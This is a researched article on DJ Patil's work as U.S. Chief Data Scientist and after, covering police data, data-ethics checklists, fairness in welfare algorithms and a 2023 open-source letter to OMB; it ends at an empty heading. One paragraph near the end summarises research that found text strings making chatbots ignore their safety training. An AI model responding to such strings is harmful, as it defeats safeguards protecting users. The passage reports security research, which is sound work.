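# DJ Patil on AI policy and government use of AI

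## Who DJ Patil is and what he did in government

DJ Patil is an American mathematician, technology executive and investor who served as the first U.S. Chief Data Scientist. President Obama created the White House post for him in February 2015, and he held it until January 2017. In that role, he worked with public bodies that held a lot of data but often could not use it. Since then he has spoken and written about how the United States should build, govern and use artificial intelligence.

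Patil had already worked in both Washington and Silicon Valley. His CV, *DJ Patil* (2020), on file with a House committee, lists almost ten years at the University of Maryland, where he applied chaos theory to weather forecasting. It also lists a Defense Department fellowship in 2004 and 2005, during which he used social-network analysis to anticipate threats. He went on to work at eBay and LinkedIn. At LinkedIn he ran the security team and the data products, such as the feature that suggests people a user may know. He then led product development at RelateIQ, a start-up that Salesforce bought.

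### The post and the 2015 memorandum

Patil's full title was Deputy Chief Technology Officer for Data Policy and Chief Data Scientist, and he worked in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. His mission was to "responsibly unleash the power of data to benefit all Americans." In Science Friday's *An Exit Interview With U.S. Chief Data Scientist DJ Patil* (2016), he explained that "responsibly" meant not doing something with data just because it is possible. "All Americans" reflected his view that no technology is revolutionary until everybody benefits from it.

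In Talk Python's *A conversation with the Chief Data Scientist of the United States* (2016), Patil explained why the government needed a chief data scientist when it already had a chief statistician and a chief economist. He said that statisticians and economists do not always talk to each other, and that a growing share of useful data came from outside the federal government, so someone had to bring it together.

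Patil (2015), in *A Memo to the American People from U.S. Chief Data Scientist*, set himself four goals:

- to provide a vision of how federal data could yield the greatest social return;
- to create nationwide data policies that would make shared services possible;
- to work with agencies on good data management and on keeping their databases going for the long term;
- to recruit and retain the best data scientists for public service, where they would also link government with universities and industry.

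He also named three priority areas: precision medicine, usable data products, and "responsible data science," by which he meant policy that protects privacy and considers ethical consequences.

Patil often talked about the recruiting goal in interviews. In VentureBeat's *U.S. chief data scientist*, he called it a myth that Silicon Valley was coming to save Washington, and said he wanted technologists to do a "tour of duty" in government and then go back. He said that having a technologist in the room changes which ideas come up. In FedScoop's *Obama's biggest achievement in tech?*, he gave the example of Hack the Pentagon, in which the Defense Department invited hackers to attack its systems and report the holes. He said it happened partly because Defense Secretary Ash Carter had a technical team working just down from his office. This is one success, picked by an insider, but it shows how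 he thought technical staff affect policy.

By the end of 2016, more than 24 agencies had some kind of chief data official, and these officials met every month as a "data cabinet." Patil was hopeful about them because they were career staff, who stay when an administration leaves. The goal of maintaining databases looked less certain to be met. Patil told FedScoop that scientists whose funding had run out were asking where to put their data, and he left that question to the next team. Ten years later, Denice Ross, a former White House colleague of his and former U.S. data chief, leads a team that monitors what happens to federal data under the Trump administration. FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the ‘Lorax’ approach* (2026) describes that data as disappearing.

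### How a president's order reaches an agency

A president usually uses an executive order to set goals for federal agencies and leaves the working rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' budgets and issues binding instructions to them. OMB drafts a memorandum, sometimes asks for public comments, and then issues a final version with requirements and deadlines. Patil inherited a policy made this way. On May 9, 2013, Obama signed Executive Order 13642, which made open, machine-readable data the default for government information, and OMB issued a memorandum the same day on how agencies were to comply. After the 2023 executive order on AI, OMB followed the same process and asked for comments on draft guidance for agencies' own use of AI. *DJ Patil*, a profile page from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, records that Stanford scholars submitted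 two responses. This process is quick because Congress does not have to vote, but its results are easy to undo because a new president can revoke the order and OMB can replace the memorandum. OSTP, where Patil worked, advises and coordinates but does not issue such binding instructions, and no White House office can issue them to a city police department.

### Police departments and their data

That last limit shaped the Police Data Initiative. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014, people asked the White House why it did not make police departments publish figures on shootings by officers. Clarence Wardell, who co-led the initiative, explained in Data Skeptic's *The Police Data Initiative and the Data Driven Justice Initiative* that the White House had no power to do so. He, Ross and others, in conversation with Patil's office, instead looked for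 departments that were already publishing data. Dallas, for instance, had released twelve years of data on shootings by its officers. The team then asked other chiefs to do the same. A department joined by promising to release at least three data sets on matters such as stops, searches and uses of force.

Patil was one of several people behind the Police Data Initiative, which he helped to launch and promote. Megan Smith, the U.S. chief technology officer, and Roy Austin of the Domestic Policy Council announced it in May 2015 in the White House's *Launching the Police Data Initiative*, when 21 communities were taking part. By October 2016, 129 law enforcement agencies covering more than 44 million people were taking part, and over 170 data sets had been published. Davis, Austin and Patil reported these figures in *Growing Number of Communities are Using Data to Improve Policing*, where they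 also announced that the Justice Department would take over the program.

The hard part was the state of the records. Wardell said many departments had collected data for years without analyzing it; an investigator might pull one officer's file and leave the rest alone. Some of the data had started as notes on paper. He urged outsiders to find out who had collected the data, and how, before analyzing it. His interviewer gave an example from Los Angeles, where students found an apparent spike in crime at exactly noon every day, most likely because of rounding or a default value. Patil made the same point in a Twitter chat during launch week. In the headline of Otto's *DJ Patil on police data*, he calls cleaning data "80 percent of the hard work."

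On Talk Python, Patil attributed this to departments' lack of time to ask questions of their data, lack of technical expertise, or old computer systems, rather than to indifference. He described a University of Chicago team that studied why some officers in a southern town used excessive force. The obvious warning signs included a history of traffic accidents. Less obvious ones were having answered several suicide calls, or domestic-violence calls with children present. Dispatchers were sending officers straight from those scenes back to routine stops, and the remedy was to give the officers time to recover. Science Friday's introduction credits Patil with noticing the pattern, but he credited the Chicago researchers. Patil said the work took a few months and the step that mattered was going out to talk to the officers.

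Publishing detailed incident data can expose victims of sexual assault or domestic violence, and Wardell's team held an event in Orlando with police and victims' advocates to work on that problem. An outside review, Open Government Partnership's *Build Safer Communities with Police Open Data*, rated the commitment's ambition high and its early results "major." The partnership assesses promises to make government more open, so the rating covers the publication of data, not how officers behaved afterwards.

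A sister program, the Data-Driven Justice Initiative, began in June 2016 and went beyond publishing data. Cities and counties compared hospital records with lists of people who kept returning to jail, and tried to steer those with mental illness into treatment. Patil liked to cite Miami-Dade County, which by his figures spent about $1 million on crisis training, saved more than $10 million in a year and closed a jail. Jurisdictions that joined also promised to use "objective" risk-assessment tools before trial, so that low-risk defendants would not stay in jail just because they could not afford bond.

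That promise fits poorly with what Patil said two months after co-signing the October post. Discussing predictive policing on Science Friday, he said he wanted the public to see how officials had chosen the algorithms and data, so that the software did not become an artificial justification for stop and frisk. He also said his team was finding biased data "all over the place." Pre-trial risk scores commonly draw on criminal records, which reflect where police have looked for crime. The program's aim of jailing fewer people counts in its favor, but Davis and colleagues offered no safeguard against a biased score.

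### Precision medicine and the trust principles

The Precision Medicine Initiative, which Obama launched in January 2015, aimed to persuade at least a million Americans to give their genetic and medical information to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so that researchers could tailor treatments to individual patients. The difficulty was getting the data, because volunteers had to trust the people who would hold it.

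A working group set out to earn that trust in March 2015. Before publishing a draft in July, its members held roundtables with experts, read the bioethics literature and compared the privacy policies of existing biobanks, which store biological samples for research. The draft drew more than 100 comments. According to the White House's *Building Trust and Protecting Privacy* (2015), commenters pressed for strong data security, and the administration responded by starting a separate security framework. Commenters also asked for communications that respected differences of language and culture, and the group added this. Health Industry Washington Watch's *White House Releases Proposed Precision Medicine Initiative Privacy Framework* (2015) lists "reciprocity" among the draft's headings. The matching section in the final version is more concrete and covers participants' access to their own information.

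The final text, the White House's *Precision Medicine Initiative* (2015), appeared on November 9. It calls for participants to be represented at every level of the program's oversight. It prohibits selling the data or using it for targeted advertising, and it bars anyone from re-identifying participants without authorization. Participants can withdraw at any time, but they cannot pull their data out of studies already begun. The program should tell them promptly about a breach and let them correct errors in their records.

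Patil sometimes gets credit for these principles, and he deserves some of it. OSTP led the working group with the NIH and the civil-rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services, and Patil signed the announcement with Jo Handelsman, OSTP's associate director for science. He told Science Friday he had learned from the work that patients themselves should take part when officials decide questions of consent and access, and that having an advocacy group speak for them is not enough.

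### The 2016 reports on civil rights and AI

The Obama White House published several reports on data, starting with one led by the presidential adviser John Podesta. They included two from 2016, one on big data and civil rights and one on the future of artificial intelligence. Patil said "we" wrote them, and he was not the sole author of either. The AI report came from public workshops and requests for information.

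On civil rights, Patil said the question was both where data could help people and where it could shut them out. A landlord may reject an applicant over an eviction record the applicant can't check. A bank may refuse a creditworthy person who has no data trail. He told Talk Python that the public wanted to know who AI would hurt and whether they could trust these systems with their children, and wasn't asking about a robot apocalypse. He cited a heart-condition test that gave African-American men too many false positives, in part because the clinical trials had included too few healthy African-American men. Specialists call this disparate error rates, meaning that a system makes mistakes more often for one group than for another. He said a company can dismiss such failures as edge cases, but in government "those edge cases have names."

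The reports' recommendations were modest. FedScoop reported that the AI work gave federal agencies a high-level framework of goals for research and development, and a White House report doesn't bind any agency until an order or an OMB memorandum follows. Patil himself stressed the recommendation that universities and other training programs teach ethics and security as core subjects to everyone who works with data. He was wary of going further, and told Talk Python, "If we're not careful, we're going to get regulation." He thought legislators would find it extremely hard to write good law for a technology that was changing so fast. He left open whether data science needed formal review boards or lighter oversight, and returned to the question in his 2018 writing on ethics.

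### After the White House

Patil's term ended with Obama's, on January 20, 2017. That September he became head of technology at Devoted Health, a new health-insurance company, and later its chief technology officer. He now sits on its board. In February 2023 he joined GreatPoint Ventures as one of three general partners, his first full-time job in venture capital. He told Axios that he wanted to work on problems such as drug discovery or national security "combined with A.I." (*DJ Patil, ex-US data scientist, joins venture firm*, 2023).

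One podcast page lists him at Greylock, another venture capital company, but that is out of date. His CV lists him there only from August 2011 to July 2013, as a data scientist in residence, and Stanford HAI lists him at GreatPoint. The mistake may have come from an investor database such as NFX, which marks both his Greylock job and the eBay job he left in 2008 as "present".

Patil comments on AI as an investor with interests in health care and defense. Purdue University's *DJ Patil* lists his fields at GreatPoint as health care, business software and national security. It also says he led a task force on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board's own *DJ Patil* (2023) lists Rebellion Defense, a military software company, among his early investments. Federal rules on medical AI or Pentagon software purchases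 could change the value of companies in these fields.

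## 2018: from a code of ethics to checklists and regulation

Patil left office without saying what kind of oversight data science needed. In February 2018 he promoted a code of ethics for data scientists. By July he and two co-authors were arguing that an oath does little on its own and that teams should work through a checklist before they release a product.

### The code of ethics

Bloomberg, the start-up BrightHive and Data for Democracy, a network of more than 2,000 people who work with data, launched the code in September 2017 as the Community Principles on Ethical Data Sharing. In Bloomberg's *Data scientists to develop their own version of the 'Hippocratic Oath'* (2017), Natalie Evans Harris of BrightHive, a former White House adviser, compared it to the oath physicians take. The organizers hoped to hear from 100,000 data scientists.

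They showed a first draft on February 6, 2018, at a Bloomberg event in San Francisco where Patil spoke. Lisa Green, who helped write the draft, recalls in *Community Principles on Ethical Data Sharing* (2018) that dozens of people attended and hundreds followed online, with workshops to collect their comments. Patil called the event the field's "Constitutional Convention," according to the author Virginia Eubanks. The draft included some specific commitments, such as having data scientists disclose how they process and store data, but much of it was looser, such as a promise to "consider" one's responsibility to solve problems that matter to people.

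Eubanks objected to who was at the convention. The drafters came mainly from industry and academia, and Data for Democracy's *Code of Ethics* presents it as a strength that the code would be "by data scientists, for data scientists." Eubanks agreed that practitioners should lead in writing their own code. But for her book *Automating Inequality* she had interviewed families subject to automated decisions, who told her that these tools worsened bias and violated their rights. She thought the drafters needed to hear from these families. Her own alternative oath includes a promise to design no system that "overturns an established legal right of the poor." That promise is easier for an outsider to check than a promise to consider something.

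Schaun Wheeler questioned the idea of a code in *On the difficulty of creating a data science code of ethics*, a HackerNoon reply to an article by Patil. He wrote that codes are just words unless someone can punish the people who ignore them, and he doubted that any data science community was cohesive enough to punish even its own members. He also saw no equivalent in data science to medicine's simple purpose of saving life. He thought the scandals that had prompted the call for a code came from poor design rather than bad intentions, so the field should worry about competence.

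Patil accepted some of this. In *Is there a data science code of ethics?*, part of an undated video course, he pointed out that doctors take the Hippocratic Oath but the administrators and business people around them may not, and may be quite willing to sell patients' data. He also said that action against a doctor who breaks the oath often takes too long. *Oaths and the ethics of automated data* goes further and argues that an oath for data scientists would mostly penalize workers and let the companies that profit from the data avoid responsibility.

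### Four objections to oaths

In July 2018 Patil, the data scientist Hilary Mason and their editor, Mike Loukides, released a short free book, *Ethics and Data Science*. The publisher, O'Reilly, also ran essays by them on its website. One of these, *Of oaths and checklists*, makes four objections to oaths:

- People take an oath once, if at all, and have no reason to keep it in mind afterward.
- Its principles are too general. Doctors who believed in doing no harm still killed patients for centuries because they didn't know they should wash their hands.
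- It can give cover to people doing unethical work, who tell themselves they must be ethical because they endorsed it.
- It doesn't connect principles to practice. Saying that researchers must obtain informed consent is much easier than obtaining it from everyone who uses a website.

A small experiment cited in Ben Green's *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) provides a little evidence for the last of these. Researchers showed software engineers the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, computing's largest professional society, and it had no effect on what the engineers did.

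The alternative came from the surgeon Atul Gawande's book *The Checklist Manifesto*. Everyone in an operating room knows not to leave a sponge inside the patient, but under stress people forget. They are much less likely to forget if someone has to tick a box after counting the sponges. The team also goes through the checklist at every operation, whereas a doctor swears an oath once.

Patil and his co-authors wanted a short list. The British government had already published a data ethics workbook, but they thought its 46 open-ended questions would probably lead developers to do no ethical thinking at all. They preferred simple questions such as "have we done this?" They conceded that a team could do a poor job and still tick the box, but it would at least be on record as saying it had done the work.

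All this assumes that the main problem is forgetting. In *Ethics and Data Science*, Loukides, Mason and Patil (2018) say they believe most people want to be fair, and call the exceptions "criminals and con artists." If so, a reminder is a sensible remedy. But it will do much less about a problem that Patil, Mason and Loukides (2018) describe in *Data's day of reckoning*, another of their July essays: the incentives of organizations that own data products haven't matched the good of the people using them.

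Patil continued to see value in codes of ethics. The July essay credits oaths with starting useful discussions, and more than a year later *Code of Ethics Can Guide Responsible Data Use* (Katherine Noyes, 2019) reported that he was still suggesting a code like the Hippocratic Oath.

### The 13 questions and the five Cs

The checklist has 13 questions, which fall into five groups.

| Subject | What the team has to answer |
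|---|---|
| Misuse and security | Have we listed how people could attack or abuse this technology? Do we have a plan to protect user data? |
| Data and team | Have we tested whether the training data is fair and representative? Have we studied where bias could come from? Does our team have a range of backgrounds and opinions? |
| Consent | What kind of consent do we need? Do we have a way to collect it? Have we explained clearly what users are agreeing to? |
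| Results | Have we tested for fairness between groups of users? Have we tested for disparate error rates? Do we keep checking for model drift? |
| When things go wrong | Can people get redress if the results harm them? Can we shut the software down if it behaves badly? |

Model drift means that a model gets worse, or less fair, as the world comes to differ from its training data, so a test before launch isn't enough. Teams are supposed to go through the list at the start of a project, to avoid later surprises, and again at each stage up to release. They should move on only when every answer is yes, although "what kind of consent do we need?" isn't a yes-or-no question.

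O'Reilly's *The five Cs* also offers five broader guidelines for discussing a product, which put into practice a golden rule that you should treat other people's data as you would want them to treat yours.

Consent is agreement between the people who provide data and the people who use it about what will be collected and why. It is usually all or nothing. A hospital patient who signs a consent form, for example, generally can't allow some uses of the data and refuse others. Clarity means that people understand what they are agreeing to. Facebook users who took a Cambridge Analytica quiz may have realized they were handing over their answers, but they may not have known they were also giving access to their friends' data. Consistency means behaving predictably over time, because people can't trust a company that changes how it interprets its own promises. This includes keeping data safe.

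Control means that people can find out what is happening to their data and change or delete it. Consequences are the harms that a product might do to a person or a group, which the team should consider before release. For example, the fitness company Strava published data in 2018 to help people find places to run and cycle, and accidentally revealed military bases and patrol routes in Iraq and Afghanistan. Patil and his co-authors did not conclude that companies should keep all their data private, and cited the Internal Revenue Service, which opened tax data to researchers under tight controls and did no apparent harm.

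The checklist doesn't cover all five. Its consent questions deal with consent and clarity, but none of its questions covers whether users can see their data or have it deleted, so a team could answer yes to everything and still give people no control. Patil's spoken version in the video course is a bit broader, and includes who will maintain the model and what happens if the team has to take data away.

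### What a test for disparate error rates can show

In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses a model to flag claims that may be fraudulent. Two groups of customers commit fraud at the same rate, but the model makes more mistakes about one of them.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims (1%) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest claims | 7,920 | 1,980 | 9,900 |
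| Honest claims that the model flags | 396 (5%) | 198 (10%) | 594 (6%) |

If the insurer looks only at the last column, it sees that the model wrongly flags 6% of honest claims. That figure is close to group A's rate because A files most of the claims. But an honest customer in group B is twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A, so group B receives a third of the wrongful flags while filing 20% of the claims.

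The checklist requires the insurer to run this test but doesn't set an acceptable gap. A team that found error rates of 5% and 10% and launched anyway could truthfully answer yes when asked whether it had tested for disparate error rates. The separate question about fairness doesn't set a limit either, since Loukides and colleagues thought that defining fairness was "perhaps impossible" and that teams didn't have to do it in advance. The comparison with surgery fails here because everyone agrees that no sponges should be left in the patient, but not on how large a gap in error rates is acceptable.

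There is also no obvious fix. The insurer could demand stronger evidence before flagging a claim from group B. If that brought B's rate down to 5%, the insurer would flag 99 fewer honest customers, and B's share of the wrongful flags would fall to 20%. But the insurer would probably miss some real fraud in group B, and it would be treating customers differently based on their group. It would also have to know which group each customer belongs to. The February draft code told data scientists to remove data on race, gender, disability and religion where possible to reduce bias, and a team that followed this strictly could not run the July test.

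Amsterdam ran into this problem in practice when it built Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city defined fairness as wrongful investigations falling equally on different groups. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that in the first tests the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city changed how much weight the model gave to different cases in its training data, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed. The city then reported in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

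In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction, with women and Dutch nationals now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The city ended the project after spending roughly €500,000. Journalists who analyzed the model found that it also wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had missed because it hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

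The case gives the checklist some support. The city kept testing after launch and was able to shut the system down, both of which are on the list, and it stopped before the model was in general use. Rotterdam and France's social security agency, by contrast, admitted that they had never checked their fraud models for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A rule requiring them to check would have been an improvement.

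But Amsterdam had also consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates. A year before the pilot, the council told the city to drop the project, and the city went ahead anyway. The council objected to profiling applicants at all when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Eubanks makes a similar complaint, and the checklist doesn't address it. The checklist includes a question about diversity on the team but none about whether the people a system will judge were consulted. This omission is surprising because Patil's work on precision medicine had convinced him that patients should take part in decisions about their data.

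Ben Green cites Patil's call for a code as part of a wider effort to solve political problems with professional ethics. He argues that ethics codes rest on vague principles that hide disagreement about what a good outcome would be. A data scientist who builds a tool for deciding who gets a job offer or where the police patrol is taking part in that decision. In his view, even a perfectly accurate and fair risk score can do harm if it lends legitimacy to an unjust practice. His argument about codes also applies to the checklist, because none of its 13 questions is whether the team should build the product.

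Green can't supply the insurer's missing number either. He argues that no correct number exists and that people, including people outside the company, have to reach one through debate. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam city councilor, made a similar point about Smart Check, saying that what counts as bias and when profiling is justified are political or ethical questions that "you cannot put into a checkbox." Researchers who favor checklists accept this limit too. Michael Madaio and three colleagues at Microsoft Research developed one for fairness, and *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarizes their view that a procedure alone can't overcome conflicts between values.

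### Who can stop a product

Patil and his co-authors did not expect the checklist to work by itself. They wrote in *Data's day of reckoning* that a single employee who objects to a product is easy to overrule, so they proposed changes to how companies are run.

Patil and his co-authors proposed that anyone on a data team should be able to halt a product. They took the idea from Toyota, where a worker who saw a problem could pull a cord to stop the production line until managers and operators had discussed it. A product or feature would likewise stay offline until the team had resolved the problem.

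Employees should also be able to take a concern to senior leaders without fear of retaliation. The State Department has a dissent channel through which any diplomat can reach the secretary of state, and American health plans have a compliance officer who reports directly to the board. (Patil was working for a health insurer at the time.) If raising a concern internally fails, an outside body such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, could investigate whistleblowers' reports and keep them confidential unless the company had crossed an agreed line.

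The third change was to put an ethics problem in job interviews. Patil and his co-authors had used one in which the candidate is not supposed to use race in a model, discovers that another variable is a proxy for it, and must decide what to do. There is no single right answer, and the interviewer wants to see how the candidate thinks about the problem. In the video course, Patil said that a proxy may be fine in some cases and "absolutely not" in others. He also wanted candidates to ask the company about ethics and judge it by the response.

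These measures partly answer Wheeler's objection. Data scientists may not be cohesive enough to discipline each other, but an employer can hold back a release or protect someone who complains, if it wants to. The authors noted that Google adopted its AI principles only after significant internal protest and several resignations, and that companies often point to their principles to distract from unethical projects. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reviews research in which teams under tight deadlines put business goals first and treat fairness as optional or as something to do if there is time. The checklist was meant to counter this deadline pressure. A company that never adopts any of these measures faces no penalty, so Wheeler's objection still stands for the firms that most need the rules.

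### The case for and against regulation

Patil was wary of regulation in 2016 but friendlier to it in 2018. In *Ethics + Data Science*, Patil (2018) listed the European Union's new data protection law and California's privacy law among several efforts to reduce the harm from data, and wrote, "I'm a fan of these efforts."

*Data's day of reckoning* is more doubtful, though it acknowledges that law has raised ethical standards elsewhere. After the Tuskegee study, in which researchers abused their subjects, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, and review boards became a standard part of American research on people. The paper raises three problems with using law to do the same for data.

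One argument against regulation is that the technology has usually moved on by the time officials have agreed on a policy. This is a good argument against rules that specify a technique. It is weaker against a rule requiring insurers to measure their error rates for different groups, because that would make sense whatever model they used. The European law already gives people the right to obtain their data and have it removed, a kind of control that the checklist leaves out.

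The authors also complain that the committees that write policy often lack technical experts, and cite the debate over whether to build back doors into encryption. They admit this has an upside, because technologists are too easily swayed by "what technology wants." Still, the lack of experts is a reason to put more of them in government, as Patil had tried to do, rather than not to regulate.

Finally, they reject the medical model, in which a review board assesses an experiment before it begins. They say such boards are too complex and too slow to adapt to new technology, and that this is why the Obama administration spent nearly eight years trying to update the federal rules on consent. But those eight years mostly show how slowly the government changes its rules, not how long a board would take to review a fraud model or whether the delay would be worth it for a system that decides who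 gets investigated.

Their proposals rely on the law more than the authors acknowledge. Health plans have a protected way to raise concerns because the law requires one. The authors suggest that a new consumer data protection agency could take whistleblowers' reports, and they conclude that "we may need to consider regulation" to protect users and society, but they don't say what it should require. Patil ended his own article that September by telling data scientists, "No one is coming, it's up to us," and he still had doubts about legislation in 2025 and 2026.

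## 2023 and 2024: federal AI rules, open source and technical staff

The checklist Patil and his co-authors published in 2018 was voluntary. In 2023 the White House drafted rules that would require federal agencies to take some of the same steps, such as checking an AI system for discrimination before relying on it. Patil and six others responded to the draft with a short letter about open source software, which is software whose source code anyone may view, use, change and distribute.

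### What the order and the draft memo asked of agencies

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. New America's *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* (2023) gives its length as 20,000 words. Among other things, the order directed OMB to write rules for agencies' own use of AI, and OMB published a draft two days later.

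Under the draft, each agency would name a chief AI officer to promote the technology and manage its risks. Some of the strictest rules covered rights-impacting AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision affecting someone's civil rights, liberties or access to services. The rules depended on how an agency used a system, so a program that summarizes text might need little attention when it condenses news articles but a lot when it helps staff review applications for veterans' benefits.

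An agency with rights-impacting AI would have to assess its likely impact, test it under real conditions, look for discrimination, consult the people affected and notify those it harmed. Apart from the consultation, much of this was on the 2018 checklist. The bigger difference was that an agency that didn't comply would have to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. One commenter doubted that OMB had the power to order this. In response, OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) cited two recent laws on federal AI. But OMB declined to commit to any further penalty, such as tying an agency's budget to its compliance.

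The order also called for a government-wide "talent surge" to bring people with AI skills into agencies quickly.

### The letter of December 4, 2023

Stanford HAI (2023) published the letter, which is dated one day before OMB stopped taking comments. Among the signers, Daniel Ho and Percy Liang are Stanford professors, and Kit Rodolfa was research director of Ho's Stanford lab, the RegLab. Tim O'Reilly runs the company that published Patil's ethics book. Todd Park and Jennifer Pahlka, like Patil, had held senior technology posts in the White House. Patil had also been chief technology officer of the Biden-Harris transition, where he led the development of technology policies, according to his Defense Science Board biography, *DJ Patil*.

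Ho, Pahlka and Rodolfa also signed a second Stanford response, which urged OMB to distinguish between AI uses with different levels of risk. Patil did not sign it, according to the list of signers in Stanford HAI's *Responses to OMB's Request for Comment on Draft Policy Guidance* (2023).

The open-source letter began by praising a sentence in the draft that told agencies to give AI developers access to open-source libraries and other tools. It asked OMB to go further and cite its own Federal Source Code Policy, issued in August 2016 while Patil was in office. According to the letter, that policy meant agencies should default to open source when they develop or acquire code, and agencies had piloted a requirement that at least 20% of new software be open source.

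The signers also argued that open code is robust and that agencies can reuse it. The U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team, had built tools for dealing with climate change this way. New worries about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, were a likely objection, but the signers said that the "vast majority" of federal AI was of other kinds. They also argued that secrecy is a poor defense, because open code lets more people find and fix its flaws.

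The 2016 policy is a precedent, but a weaker one than the letter suggests. The 20% minimum applied to newly written custom code during a three-year pilot, so an agency could meet it and keep the other 80% closed. The policy also did not require agencies to choose open source over a commercial product. Still, the signers made a modest request, asking OMB to connect its new memo to a policy it already had.

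### How much federal AI is generative

The signers supported their claim about foundation models with a 2019 report that Ho had co-written, three years before ChatGPT came out. The evidence was old by December 2023, but the claim seems to have been right at the time. Most agencies have to publish an inventory of how they use AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, compared the inventories of 11 agencies in a July 2025 report. Generative AI accounted for 32 of 571 uses in 2023 (about 6%) and 282 of 1,110 in 2024 (about 25%).

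So most listed uses in 2024 were still of other kinds, but the share had grown fourfold within a year of the letter. Counting uses also understates the change, because a chatbot open to a whole department can count as one use, just like a model that a single office runs. ExecutiveGov reports that the Defense Department, which doesn't have to publish an inventory, has since introduced a generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, and made its use mandatory. The platform had more than one million users in its first 30 days, according to the notes to *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026), a podcast with the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael.

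GenAI.mil runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. This matters for the letter because an agency can publish code that its own staff or contractors wrote, but it usually can't publish a model that belongs to a vendor. As agencies rely more on bought models, a policy on custom code can make less of their AI public.

Patil was probably studying generative AI himself when he signed. In October 2023 the Pentagon set up a Defense Science Board task force to examine the technology's security weaknesses, unintended harm and possible military uses. The Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2023) doesn't name the task force's members, but this is most likely the one that the podcast notes *DJ Patil* describe him as co-chairing in 2024.

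### What open scrutiny can find

In a footnote, the signers acknowledged that openness is more complicated for a foundation model than for ordinary software. Source code is the instructions that programmers write. Model weights are the numbers a model learns from its training data, and a developer can publish one without the other. They added that openness also depends on documentation, data and computing power.

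The same distinction applies to much smaller models. Someone who read only the source code of the hypothetical insurer's fraud model would not find the gap in its error rates. To find it, they would need the weights, a set of test claims and a way to tell which group each customer belonged to. With that kind of access, outsiders can find things that officials miss, as journalists did with Amsterdam's welfare model.

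On security, the signers quoted the programmer Eric Raymond's line that "with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." This holds only if people look for the bugs. The Heartbleed flaw sat for two years in OpenSSL, open-source software that protected a large share of the world's websites, before anyone reported it in 2014. The signers could reply that such a flaw might have lasted longer in a closed program, and they cited research on how many weaknesses automated testing has found in open-source projects.

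The signers cited a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues as an example of open research that uncovers weaknesses in AI models. Zou's team used models with public weights to find strings of text that made a chatbot ignore its safety training, and the strings also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. Public weights helped the researchers discover the problem, but they would help an attacker in the same way. A developer can also patch a program and ask everyone to update, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The signers' case is therefore stronger for source code, which is the main subject of their letter, than for the weights of powerful models.

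### What OMB did about open source

OMB received 208 comments and issued the final memo, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. The letter seems to have had some effect. In its summary of the comments on open source, OMB repeated the signers' sentence about the "responsible, accountable, and transparent use of AI" almost word for word, and noted that some commenters wanted OMB to rely on the 2016 policy. Other people may have asked for the same thing, so the effect may not be due to the letter alone.

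OMB went further than they had asked. It added a subsection requiring agencies to share the custom code they develop for AI, including models and model weights, with the rest of the government and the public. The letter had treated weights as a separate matter and made no request about them. The requirement has exceptions, such as when sharing would break a law or contract or put privacy or national security at risk.

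In the same reply, OMB rejected requests that every agency be made to publish the source code and training data of its AI systems, with no discretion to withhold anything. It said this could conflict with existing limits on releasing classified information, personal data and sensitive police records. Agencies therefore had to share AI code they had developed, unless an exception applied, but did not have to disclose the workings of every system they used.

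### Safeguards for individuals

The letter doesn't discuss what should happen to a person whom a federal AI system treats unfairly. Other commenters focused on this and asked for the kinds of protection that civil rights groups had long sought. OMB didn't identify in its summary which commenters made which requests.

| What commenters asked for | What OMB did |
|---|---|
| Limit or abolish waivers of the safeguards | Kept waivers, but required chief AI officers to recertify them every year and publish a summary of each with the reason for it |
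| Ban uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition | Banned none of them, but told agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks |
| Give people fuller notice before an agency uses AI on them | Rejected a single standard, because government decisions vary so much |
| Stop agencies from shielding police and immigration systems by calling them national security systems | Kept the exemption, which the executive order required |
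| Respond to doubts about the accuracy and fairness of facial recognition | Added more biometric uses to the list presumed to be rights-impacting, and recommended that agencies check accuracy |

The final memo also let people choose a human decision over an AI one where practicable, but an agency didn't have to offer this choice if it used the AI only to detect fraud. A federal version of Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have fallen under this exception. The agency would still have had to consult a group representing welfare applicants, but it could have gone ahead over the group's objections, as Amsterdam did. OMB also narrowed the rules on discrimination to focus on data that agencies already had, which may not be enough to test whether error rates differ between groups.

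Open source helps with some of this, because published code can let researchers or lawyers discover that a system is faulty. But a veteran who loses a benefit needs to know that AI played a part, and then needs someone to appeal to. Patil cared about such people. "The data points have names," he told an audience at Coe College in Iowa in February 2024, according to *Nation's first data chief* (Miller, 2024). But the letter he signed two months earlier left it to others to make sure people are notified and can appeal.

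### What Patil said himself

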